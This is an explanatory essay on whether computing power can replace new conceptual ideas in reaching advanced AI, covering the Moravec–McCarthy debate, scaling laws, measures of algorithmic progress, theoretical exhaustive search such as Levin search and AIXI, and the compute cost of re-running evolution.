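# Whether Computing Power Can Replace New Ideas in Reaching Advanced AI

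## What computing power, algorithms and insight mean in this dispute

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence, meaning systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work, are often based on computing power ("compute"), whose price and supply follow long trends that are easy to extrapolate. These forecasts assume that enough compute, applied with known or even crude methods, will produce advanced AI. Critics reply that fundamental ideas are still missing, that nobody can predict when they will arrive, and that the forecasts therefore leave out the most important factor. The two sides have disagreed for about fifty years over how far compute and better methods can substitute for each other.

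Two questions are often confused in this dispute. The first is whether today's methods would reach advanced AI given enough compute, however much that is. The second is how much compute researchers save when they improve a method, and how quickly those savings accumulate. Answering one doesn't answer the other. Improvements could save enormous amounts of compute without bringing the methods anywhere near advanced AI, and known methods could be sufficient in principle but require more compute than anyone will ever pay for. Because there are many estimates of these savings, people can easily mistake them for an answer to the first question.

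### Where the argument began

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, argued that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times too weak, and that this shortage explained much of the field's disappointing progress. He estimated the shortage in two ways. First, he used the anatomy of the eye and the visual cortex to estimate that human vision performs some ten thousand simple operations on million-point images every second. The PDP-10, a typical laboratory machine, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Second, he calculated that 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, give 40 trillion bits per second, compared with fewer than ten million for the PDP-10. He concluded from the falling price of electronics that in about ten years a million dollars would buy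 the missing power.

Moravec doubted that intelligence was very hard to build, because it had evolved separately in octopuses, birds and mammals. He compared the problem to flight, writing that "with enough power anything will fly." Inventors with weak engines struggled, he argued, and the fine points of aerodynamics were easier to work out once clumsy aeroplanes were in the air.

Moravec's essay said that brute-force solutions, which try possibilities in bulk, already existed for most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. He also argued that fast machines would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment, and that this would produce efficient methods sooner than theory would. On that view, more computing power leads to new insight as well as making crude methods practical.

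John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied within three weeks. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in computing power. But he thought existing ideas might fall short even with a billion times the power, and that existing computers could already achieve human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. He called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false", arguing that a working method would eventually finish even on a slow machine. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process a million-point image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much machine time. If the method existed, he should have been able to show it working on a single picture.

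This is a strong reply to the claim that the methods were already known, but a weaker one to the argument from experiment, because a researcher who waits two days per picture cannot run many trials.

Neither man changed his position much afterwards. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) maintained that AI performance improves at the same pace as researchers' hardware, though he now expected cheap machines of brain scale in the 2020s, decades later than his first estimate. Some people thought the hardware was sufficient and only the concepts were missing. He answered in *ripples and puddles* that this might be plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

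McCarthy (2007), in *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, thought the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them". He reported that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that nobody could therefore predict the date of human-level AI. He argued that when a program needs a great deal of computation to equal a person, its designers do not understand the task. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and made up for a missing mental mechanism with many millions of times as much calculation. This example partly concedes the case for computing power, which had replaced understanding in chess. It had not done so in the board game Go, and McCarthy called the weakness of Go programs scandalous.

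Go programs beat the best human players about a decade later, and Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) used Go as evidence, along with chess, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from trial and reward), argued that general methods that can use more computation win in the long run over methods that build in human knowledge. In his view, researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, but it grows massively over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, and the hand-built knowledge becomes a hindrance. He named search and learning as the two techniques that seem to scale without limit.

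Sutton compared research strategies; he did not claim that all the necessary ideas have been found. The winning methods in his examples were themselves inventions: statistical models of speech, learning by self-play, and networks with a particular built-in structure for images. All his examples are also successes chosen in hindsight. They are decent evidence for preferring methods that scale, but they don't show whether advanced AI will need more such methods than we have now.

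The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's post six days later with *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that image-recognition networks work because people designed their front end to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the frame. A network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more compute. People also assemble the training data, label it and choose the architecture. Brooks concluded that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere, and he wanted comparisons to count everything a solution requires, including human work. He also doubted that ever-larger training runs were sustainable, given their expense and the slowing of improvements in chips. Developers have still kept spending. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the data-centre investments that AI companies have announced at hundreds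 of billions of dollars. Brooks's point about ingenuity has held up better, and it explains why compute and ideas are so hard to separate in the historical record.

### Counting compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. FLOP measures how much work a job takes, while FLOP/s measures how fast a machine is, in operations per second.

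Training compute is the computation used to produce a model. For a language model, the usual estimate is 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes in training. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model. It can partly replace training compute. Bengio and colleagues report large gains on mathematics, software and science problems when models generate intermediate steps before they answer.

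Experiment compute is the computing power a laboratory uses to test ideas, as distinct from the final training run. If Moravec was right that compute produces insight, this is the compute that does so, but most measurements in this field leave it out. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early attempt by two OpenAI researchers to measure improvements in methods, lists among its limitations that it counts only the final run of an optimised model and no other development costs.

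### How error falls as models grow

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the most common one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of text. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the error from limited model size, which shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows. B/D^β is the error from limited data, which shrinks as the number of tokens, D, grows. Researchers train many models of different sizes and choose the five constants that best fit the results. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the law, gives the original values as E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849.

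With those constants, the model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, has a loss of about 2.11, which is 0.41 above the floor. Making both the model and the data ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss to about 1.90. That roughly halves the removable part of the loss, the part above the floor, to 0.20.

The constants are somewhat uncertain. The replication refitted the formula to the same experiments and found values for E and β that differ significantly from the published ones. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to a different type of language model and gets a higher value for E, so E cannot depend on the text alone. The formula was still the standard baseline in August 2026, when *Skaling* (2026) proposed a modified law with lower error in most comparisons. For predictions far outside the fitted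 range, which are the ones forecasters care about, the improvement was about sixfold in one test and slight in another. No term in the formula connects loss to specific abilities, such as running a company or proving a theorem, so even a perfect fit would not settle whether known methods reach advanced AI.

### Expressing a better method as compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The standard measure for a single improvement is the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it in four steps:

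1. Train a model by the old method with compute C and record its performance.
2. Apply the new method at the same C and record the better performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ with which the old method would match that better performance.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain since some reference date. If a new method has a gain of 2, a training run of 10^24 FLOP performs like a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP with the old method, so its effective compute is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. With the constants above, doubling compute removes about a tenth of the error above the floor, so a method that removes a tenth of that error without extra compute has a gain of about 2.

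Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If the laboratory later uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP and its methods have reached a gain of 4, its effective compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Hernandez and Brown used this calculation to estimate that effective compute in the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, with a factor of 300,000 from physical compute and 25 from better methods. They called the estimate speculative.

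A single figure for the gain doesn't show how much it varies by task or whether the method makes the model more expensive to run. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human examples and preferences, had a gain equivalent to more than 3,900 times the training compute for following instructions, but no gain for many other language tasks. On a mathematics benchmark, having a second model rate 100 candidate solutions and submit the best was worth more than 26 times the training compute, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive to produce.

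The gain from an innovation may also depend on the size of the training run. In the simplest case, an innovation is scale-invariant, meaning it gives the same gain at every size. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses a shorter scaling law in compute (c) alone, loss = L₀ + a·c^(−b). If a new method lowers a and leaves b unchanged, the gain is a fixed factor. If it raises b, the gain grows with c, and the innovation is scale-dependent. According to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the usual picture of a fixed shift is too simple because gains can depend on scale. The essay also argues that much of what passes for algorithmic progress may be better training data, and it calls the two together "software progress".

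Rates of progress are sometimes given as a yearly factor and sometimes as a halving time, the time it takes the compute requirement to fall by half. The halving time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln r, where r is the yearly factor. A rate of 3 times a year gives 12 × 0.693 / 1.099, or about 7.6 months. A rate of 2 times a year gives 12 months, and 10 times a year gives about 3.6. Because these rates compound, a task that once took 10^24 FLOP takes about 4 × 10^21 after five years at 3 times a year, and 10^19 after five years at 10 times a year.

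### Cheaper versus possible at all

All of these measures require an old method that works. To find the compute-equivalent gain of a better image classifier, a researcher trains the old and new classifiers to the same accuracy and compares the FLOP each one used. A conceptual insight, as critics of compute-based forecasts mean it, achieves something that tuning existing methods would not, either by making it possible or by vastly reducing the compute it takes. In such cases the old method never reached the target, so nobody has carried out the run that would measure C′, and researchers have to estimate the gain from extrapolation or theory.

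Hernandez and Brown acknowledged this gap. Their series starts with AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern interest in neural networks, and measures how much less compute later networks needed to match its accuracy. It leaves out any compute AlexNet itself saved over its predecessors. They guessed that scaling up an earlier game-playing program, DQN, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute or more. They also argued that, further back, algorithmic progress led from brute-force search to methods whose compute needs grow far more slowly with the size of the problem.

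The gain from a better sorting method grows with the length of the list. A naive method takes about n² steps to sort n items, while a good one takes about n × log₂ n on average. The naive method therefore takes about 100 times as many steps for a thousand items, 50,000 times as many for a million, and more than 30 million times as many for a billion, so it is impractical for very long lists. Hernandez and Brown concluded that their figures probably understate progress, since the advances that first make a capability possible likely account for the larger part of it.

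A steady measured rate of 3 times a year gives almost no information about how often the larger kind of step occurs, so the critics are right that extending the rate leaves something out. But past steps of that kind do not show that getting from present methods to advanced AI will require another.

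## What theory says about solving problems by exhaustive search

Exhaustive search, which generates every candidate answer and checks each in turn, can solve a large class of problems if it has enough compute. It requires almost no understanding of the problem, but the amount of compute it needs is usually absurd. Comparing it with better methods shows how much compute an understanding of the problem can replace.

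### The game tree of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, and rules that forbid repeated positions guarantee that every game ends. A programmer who knew only the rules could therefore write a program that lists every legal first move, every reply to each of them, and so on through every possible game. The program would then work backwards from the final positions, assuming at each step that the player to move picks their best option. When it got back to the empty board, it would have a perfect first move.

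The game tree of Go is too large to search exhaustively in practice. There are about 3 × 10^25 ways to play the first ten moves and, ignoring captures, about 10^249 ways to play the first hundred. A machine that had examined 10^18 positions every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10^35. The programs that beat the best human players used learned systems to guide their search through a tiny part of the tree.

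The 2022 blog essay *Biological Anchors*, which reviews a forecast based on compute, uses Go to argue that compute and understanding trade off against each other. Someone who knew nothing about Go strategy could search the whole game tree, and someone who knew nothing about building minds could re-run evolution. On this view, an insight reduces the compute needed to do something that was already possible, so a forecast that allows for algorithmic progress also allows for insight. The essay also mocks this argument with a Victorian scientist who expects ever-larger ships to reach space, and who points out that you could always stand the ship on its end and climb it. The objection is fair because a method that needs more compute than the universe could supply is no use to a forecaster, who has to know how much insight must reduce that requirement.

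### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a method that extends exhaustive search to every problem whose answers are quick to check. Factoring a large number is one example, because anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors.

The introductory guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* starts with just two programs, A and B, either of which might solve the problem faster. A computer can run them side by side at half speed and stop when one finishes, which takes at most twice as long as the faster program alone. Levin's method does the same with all programs:

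1. List every possible program as a string of bits.
2. Give each program a share of the computing time that depends on its length. A program of L bits gets a fraction 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the share.
3. Whenever a program produces an answer, check it, since most programs produce nonsense.
4. Stop at the first correct answer.

The search works without anyone knowing in advance which program will succeed. If some program of L bits would solve the problem in time T, including the time to check the answer, it gets one step in every 2^L, so the whole search takes at most about 2^L × T. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives this bound.

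If the best program takes one second to run and is 20 bits long, the search can take up to about a million times as long, or 12 days. At 100 bits the factor is about 10^30, and the search can take up to 4 × 10^22 years. At 1,000 bits the factor is about 10^301. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of ordinary text, and most useful programs are far longer.

*Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* points out that this factor may be huge but does not grow with the size of the problem. Theorists who ignore constant factors therefore call Levin's search optimal, even though the constant accounts for nearly all of the running time. Versions that search a small, well-chosen set of programs can be practical, and Hutter cites successful uses on difficult machine-learning problems.

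### What a bit of knowledge is worth

If a researcher works out k of the program's L bits, the search has to try only the possible values of the other L − k bits. This reduces the computation required by a factor of 2^k, to about 2^(L−k) × T. For a 1,000-bit program, knowing 900 bits reduces the number of candidates from about 10^301 to about 10^30. Each known bit helps as much as doubling the computing power, which is one exact sense in which insight trades against compute.

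Knowledge rarely comes as bits of a program, but it can still shorten the search. The version of Levin's search in *The New AI* gives each program a share of time, P, that represents the searcher's initial bias about where the answer lies. If the right program takes time T to run, the search takes roughly T/P. A hunch that makes the right program's share a thousand times larger makes the search about a thousand times shorter, which is equivalent to knowing about ten bits of the program. A bad hunch makes the share smaller and the search longer, and if it excludes the right program, the search never succeeds.

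Faster hardware does very little for blind search, because each extra bit of program length doubles the search time. The million-fold increase that Moravec wanted is a factor of about 2^20. With Levin's method, it would let a machine find programs 20 bits longer than before, which is less than three characters of text. Levin had already shown that the brute-force solutions Moravec relied on exist for problems with checkable answers, but the extra power would only have mattered for methods with most of the necessary knowledge already built in.

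The requirement for a quick check also rules out much of what people want from advanced AI. To test whether a program can run a company, someone would have to let it run one, perhaps for years, and the search would have to repeat that test for an enormous number of candidates.

### AIXI and its time-bounded version

AIXI, a hypothetical agent that Hutter defined in 2000, applies exhaustive search to acting in an unknown world. The agent receives observations and a reward, which is a number it has to make as large as possible over time. Each decision requires the following calculation:

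1. List every program that could be generating the agent's surroundings, meaning every program that would have produced all its observations and rewards so far, given its actions.
2. Weight each program by 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more.
3. For every possible plan, including what to do after each possible observation, calculate the average total reward using those weights.
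4. Take the first action of the best plan, then repeat with the new observation.

No computer can do this exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever produce anything. Hutter therefore defined AIXI-tl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. He describes it as superior to any other agent within the same limits and estimates its computing time to be on the order of t × 2^l. With l = 1,000, that is again about 10^301 times as long as running a single program.

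AIXI shows that a short definition, with no theory of vision, language or reasoning in it, can specify highly capable behaviour. The definition does not include a way to calculate that behaviour with a practical amount of computing power, or a way to write a reward that captures what people want.

### The fastest algorithm, apart from the constants

Hutter's 2002 paper removes the huge multiplier from Levin's search. He constructed an algorithm that solves any well-defined problem at most five times more slowly than the fastest program that provably solves it, apart from some added terms. The algorithm divides its time between three tasks:

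- It spends 10% going through all possible proofs, looking for any that show that some program p solves the problem within a time limit t_p.
- It spends 10% calculating those limits for the input at hand, x, to find out which of the proven programs is fastest.
- It spends 80% running the best program found so far, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and switches when a better one turns up.

The repeated restarts can waste a factor of four, and only 80% of the time goes to running programs, so the overall factor is 4/0.8 = 5. The full bound is:

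time(x) ≤ 5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

The constants d_p and c_p don't depend on the input, so they matter less as inputs grow. But d_p is 40 × 2^(length of p + length of t_p), and c_p is about 40 × 2^(proof length + 1) × (proof length)², up to a further constant. If the proof is only 1,000 bits long, c_p is about 10^309 steps. Hutter replaced the exponential multiplier on running time with a one-off search for the proof, which takes exponentially many steps.

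Hutter illustrates his algorithm with the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a known method takes a constant multiple of n^2.81. When he wrote, nobody knew whether a method taking about n² log n steps existed. If one does, and its correctness and running time can be proved, his algorithm matches its speed to within a factor of five on large enough matrices, even if nobody has discovered it. If that proof is 1,000 bits long, the matrices need more than 10^150 rows for this to hold.

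Hutter called his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and presented the work partly as a warning about mathematical notation that hides them. He thought better theorem-provers might shrink the constants, which would mean putting more knowledge into the search. He also wrote that the theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems.

### A claimed proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

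By contrast, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. An intractable problem has no such method, and the time needed by even the best methods may grow like 2^n.

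The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI by learning from data. She can draw as many samples as she likes from D, a distribution of situations paired with human behaviours. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, n is the length of its description, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time. Her data are free of errors, she can use any learning method that exists now or ever will, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues treat the difficulty of her task as a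 lower bound on the difficulty for real engineers, who have none of these advantages.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue by contradiction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples of inputs with one-bit labels, along with a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The solver must decide which is true. The complexity theorist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard but unproven assumptions. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the samples several times, test the resulting programs on fresh samples, and see whether the best one beat chance. That would solve an intractable problem quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists. They call existing AI systems "decoys" that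 only seem human-like because nobody has tested them critically enough.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) locates an error in the step where the solver runs Ingenia's method on the new samples. Her method has to work on human behaviour, but the Perfect-vs-Chance samples can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method could therefore succeed on human behaviour and fail on those samples without contradiction. The appendix to the original paper does assume a method that works "regardless of the distribution". The proof is valid under that assumption, but it shows only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

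Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For example, chess moves follow the rules of chess, and natural images have a layered structure. Guerzhoy observed that the same proof would apply to labelling the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, even though neural networks have learned to do this. It would even apply to telling bright images from dark ones.

One could argue that some human behaviour is unlearnable because people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including cryptographic ones whose results are designed to be unpredictable. Guerzhoy doubted that people can execute arbitrary algorithms, and noted that the training data might include the intermediate steps or the code. Someone would also have to show that the unlearnable parts matter, since failing to guess the output of a secret code does not make a system less human-like.

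His objection defeats the proof as written, but it doesn't show that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he did not claim that it does. There is also some evidence against the stronger statement by van Rooij and colleagues that present systems fail even Ingenia's low standard. At a loss of 2.11, as in the earlier example, a language model's uncertainty about the next token is about equal to a choice among eight equally likely tokens, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands, which is far better than chance for written text. This cannot refute a claim about how difficulty grows with n, but it makes their description of present systems hard to accept.

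In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy also argues that evolution is a physical process and it produced creatures that use language. If no physical process can do this tractably, then either something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth or the standard assumptions about hard problems are false. This argument is weaker than his first objection, because intractability concerns how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, while evolution had to succeed only once, at one size.

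The proof covers every possible method of learning from data, so even if it were sound, new learning methods would be as useless as more compute. It therefore would not support those who say that AI lacks fundamental ideas. The weaker result that survives, that no method can learn everything efficiently, slightly favours insight, because a successful method needs built-in assumptions that suit its data. One example is the image-recognition design that Brooks credited to human ingenuity. The result does not show whether present networks already have the assumptions that advanced AI needs.

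### Worst cases and problems with structure

Levin's and Hutter's results show what is possible in principle, but their upper limits on computation are too high to be practical. Intractability results describe the hardest cases of a general problem. Depending on its structure, a particular problem can take far less computation than those limits or the hardest cases. Guerzhoy gives the example of satisfiability, the problem of setting each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. No known method solves every case efficiently, but when each condition involves at most two variables, a computer can solve the problem quickly even for very long lists.

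Training a neural network is a much larger example. At 16 bits per parameter, the 10-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is a string of 160 billion bits, and training it takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. If each operation counted as one step, Levin's search would only get as far as programs of about 73 bits with the same amount of computation. Training can handle a far longer string because it calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error and adjusts all the parameters to reduce it, and because a vast number of settings work about equally well. Researchers learned by experiment how well this works on language.

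The 2^k rule for the value of knowledge has the same limitation. Nobody knows how to count the bits that current methods already supply toward a program for advanced AI, so the rule cannot show whether the missing knowledge would reduce the compute needed by a factor of ten or 10^300.

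## The estimated cost of re-running evolution

Natural selection is the only process known to have produced human intelligence, and it required no understanding of intelligence. Animals varied, some left more offspring than others, and after several hundred million years one species could do mathematics. A computer that repeated the same work should also produce human-level intelligence. The amount of calculation involved is therefore a candidate for an upper bound on the compute researchers would need to reach that level without any new ideas about how minds work.

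Evolution searches far more efficiently than a program that tries every possibility. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or six billion bits, and Levin's universal search would need roughly 2^(6 billion) steps to find one particular string of that length. The usual estimate for all of evolution is about 10^41 operations, or 2^136. Evolution needed far fewer steps because selection keeps partial successes and builds on them, and because it didn't have to find one particular genome.

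### Counting the calculations of nervous systems

The figure of 10^41 comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how much compute it would take to train a "transformative model", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took several estimates from biology, which she called anchors. Her evolution anchor is all the calculation that nervous systems have performed between the first animals with neurons and modern humans. It is the product of three numbers:

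1. About 10^21 animals are alive at any one time. This is the middle of the range for nematodes, a group of tiny worms, whose present population is somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22.
2. Each animal performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 connections between its neurons.
3. The process lasted about 10^16 seconds. Animals split off from other complex life about 600 million years ago, which is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds.

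The total is 10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

Worms account for most of the estimated computation because they are so numerous and have existed for so long. Seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, together perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which is close to the worms' 10^25, but people have existed for only a tiny fraction of the period.

The length of time is the most certain of the three numbers. Cotra also mentions a billion years in the same derivation, and using that figure would less than double the result. The worm population, by contrast, is uncertain by a factor of 100, and the amount of computation a nervous system performs is even more uncertain. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023), a review of the criticisms of this anchor, reports published estimates for the human brain ranging from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Cotra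 wrote that she had not investigated her inputs very thoroughly, and she spread her probabilities over many orders of magnitude around the median of 10^41. She still thought it about 90% likely that this much compute or less would be enough with 2020 methods.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made an earlier estimate in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They estimated that simulating 10^25 neurons through a billion years of evolution within one year would require a computer running at between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, or between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs. Cotra's median is towards the lower end of this range.

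### What 10^41 FLOP would take

The largest training runs of 2025 used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 24 times the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Ahuja and Schmidt cite for GPT-4. The evolution anchor is about 200 trillion (2 × 10^14) times the compute of one of those 2025 runs.

The energy needed is equally unattainable. A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP a second on 700 watts at full load, or roughly 10^12 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP takes 10^29 joules. The world uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year, so the search would use as much energy as the world does in about 170 million years at the present rate. Newer chips are a few times more efficient, but the search would still need tens of millions of years' worth of energy. Even all the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, would take 25,000 years to supply 10^29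 joules.

### Whether evolution was lucky

The argument assumes that a second run would succeed as the first did. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that the first run's success is weak evidence for this, because only those who live where intelligence has evolved can ask how hard it is to evolve. They would see a success in their own past whether intelligence evolves on nearly every planet with life or on one in a billion billion. If only a fraction p of runs succeed, the expected cost is 10^41 / p, and we can infer little about p from our own existence.

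How little our existence tells us about how easily intelligence evolves depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, which is disputed. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly picked from all the observers who actually exist. A large enough universe contains some observers even if intelligence almost never evolves, so our existence doesn't count against that possibility. Under the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to the number of observers in our position that it predicts. A universe where intelligence evolves easily has far more such observers, so our existence favours easy evolution, and the objection that it tells us little is much weaker.

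The separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses, birds and mammals, which Moravec had cited, is evidence that doesn't depend on settling this. Humans could exist only if mammals became intelligent, but our existence didn't require octopuses to be any more intelligent than clams. Octopus intelligence is therefore something like a fair second trial, and Shulman and Bostrom took such cases to limit how hard these abilities can be to evolve.

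This reply covers only the middle of the process, from neurons to clever animals. Octopuses and humans both inherited neurons from their common ancestor, so the evolution of neurons could still have been very improbable. That doesn't matter much here, since a simulation could start with neurons already in place. The later step from a clever animal to a human matters more. Only one line has produced language and science, so that step could also have been very improbable.

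Ahuja and Schmidt report that the forecaster Ege Erdil tried to estimate how much the anchor should rise to account for luck in evolution. He used a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which a planet has to pass about six very unlikely steps, and only one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that spreads through space. Repeating Earth's history 10^20 times would take 10^61 FLOP. A computer could use less computation by running one simulation for longer than any planet stays habitable. With six unlikely steps, the chance of completing them all grows roughly as the sixth power of the time available, so a run 2,000 times as long is about 10^20 times as likely to succeed. Erdil concluded that luck adds at most about six orders of magnitude, which would raise the anchor to 10^47 FLOP.

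He also gave a reason to add nothing. The abilities specific to general intelligence appeared within the last 10 million years, while Hanson's model spaces the unlikely steps evenly and puts the last one about 300 million years ago. If that is right, none of the recent developments needed much luck. But Cotra counted 600 million years of evolution, which includes that last unlikely step, and a re-run that started with the first neurons would still have to get past it. The argument therefore works only for a search that starts from a fairly advanced animal.

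### Energy as a limit on what evolution calculated

Discussions of the anchor also quote figures of 10^43 and 10^45 FLOP, neither of which is Cotra's median. Erdil arrived at 10^45 by treating the Earth as a computer with an energy budget. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets the least energy that a computer can use to erase one bit of information at k × T × ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. At 3 kelvin, about the temperature of empty space, that is roughly 3 × 10^-23 joules. The 4 × 10^24 joules that the Earth absorbs each year would therefore pay for about 10^47 erasures. Erdil then made four reductions:

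- Each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times as much energy as the theoretical minimum.
- Only a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy goes into evolution at all.
- The Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than 3 kelvin, and the minimum rises with temperature.

Together these reductions remove between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settled on 11, which leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Removing 13 would leave 10^43 over the same period.

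Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten this limit by replacing the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of human beings. They argued that the average joule of sunlight surely produces less computation than the average joule in a human body. Using the brain's energy consumption gave an upper bound of about 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and using all the food a person eats gave about 2 × 10^40. Both are slightly below Cotra's median.

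However, the method as they describe it should give far larger numbers. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, the energy the Earth absorbs in a billion years would be enough for 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about three million times their figure for the brain. They must therefore have applied further reductions, and their bounds depend almost entirely on those. They warned that their conversion of energy into FLOP might be "fundamentally flawed". Energy does not yet give a tighter limit on the anchor than counting worms does.

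### The world around the animals

A re-run would have to simulate more than brains, because animals need things to see, eat and escape from, and selection acts on how well they cope. Jennifer Lin, one of the critics whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, pointed out that Cotra's calculation omits a complex environment, bodies to connect the brains to it, and a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored. She thought the simulation could take up a significant share of the total computation but doubted that it would hold up progress.

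The extra computation depends on how detailed the environment has to be. Nuño Sempere, another critic, suggested comparing it to the video game Minecraft and scientific models of the atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that the hardware recommended for Minecraft, at 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, would perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP if it ran for all of evolutionary history. The hardware for one global atmospheric model would perform 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Neither amount would add noticeably to 10^41 FLOP.

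But a single copy of Minecraft cannot hold 10^21 worms. Suppose the environment received 10^25 FLOP/s, the same budget as all the nervous systems together. The Earth has a surface of about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each plot of ten metres by ten would get enough for four copies of Minecraft. Each worm's share, however, would be only 10^4 FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what one copy needs. Giving every worm its own copy would raise the total to 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

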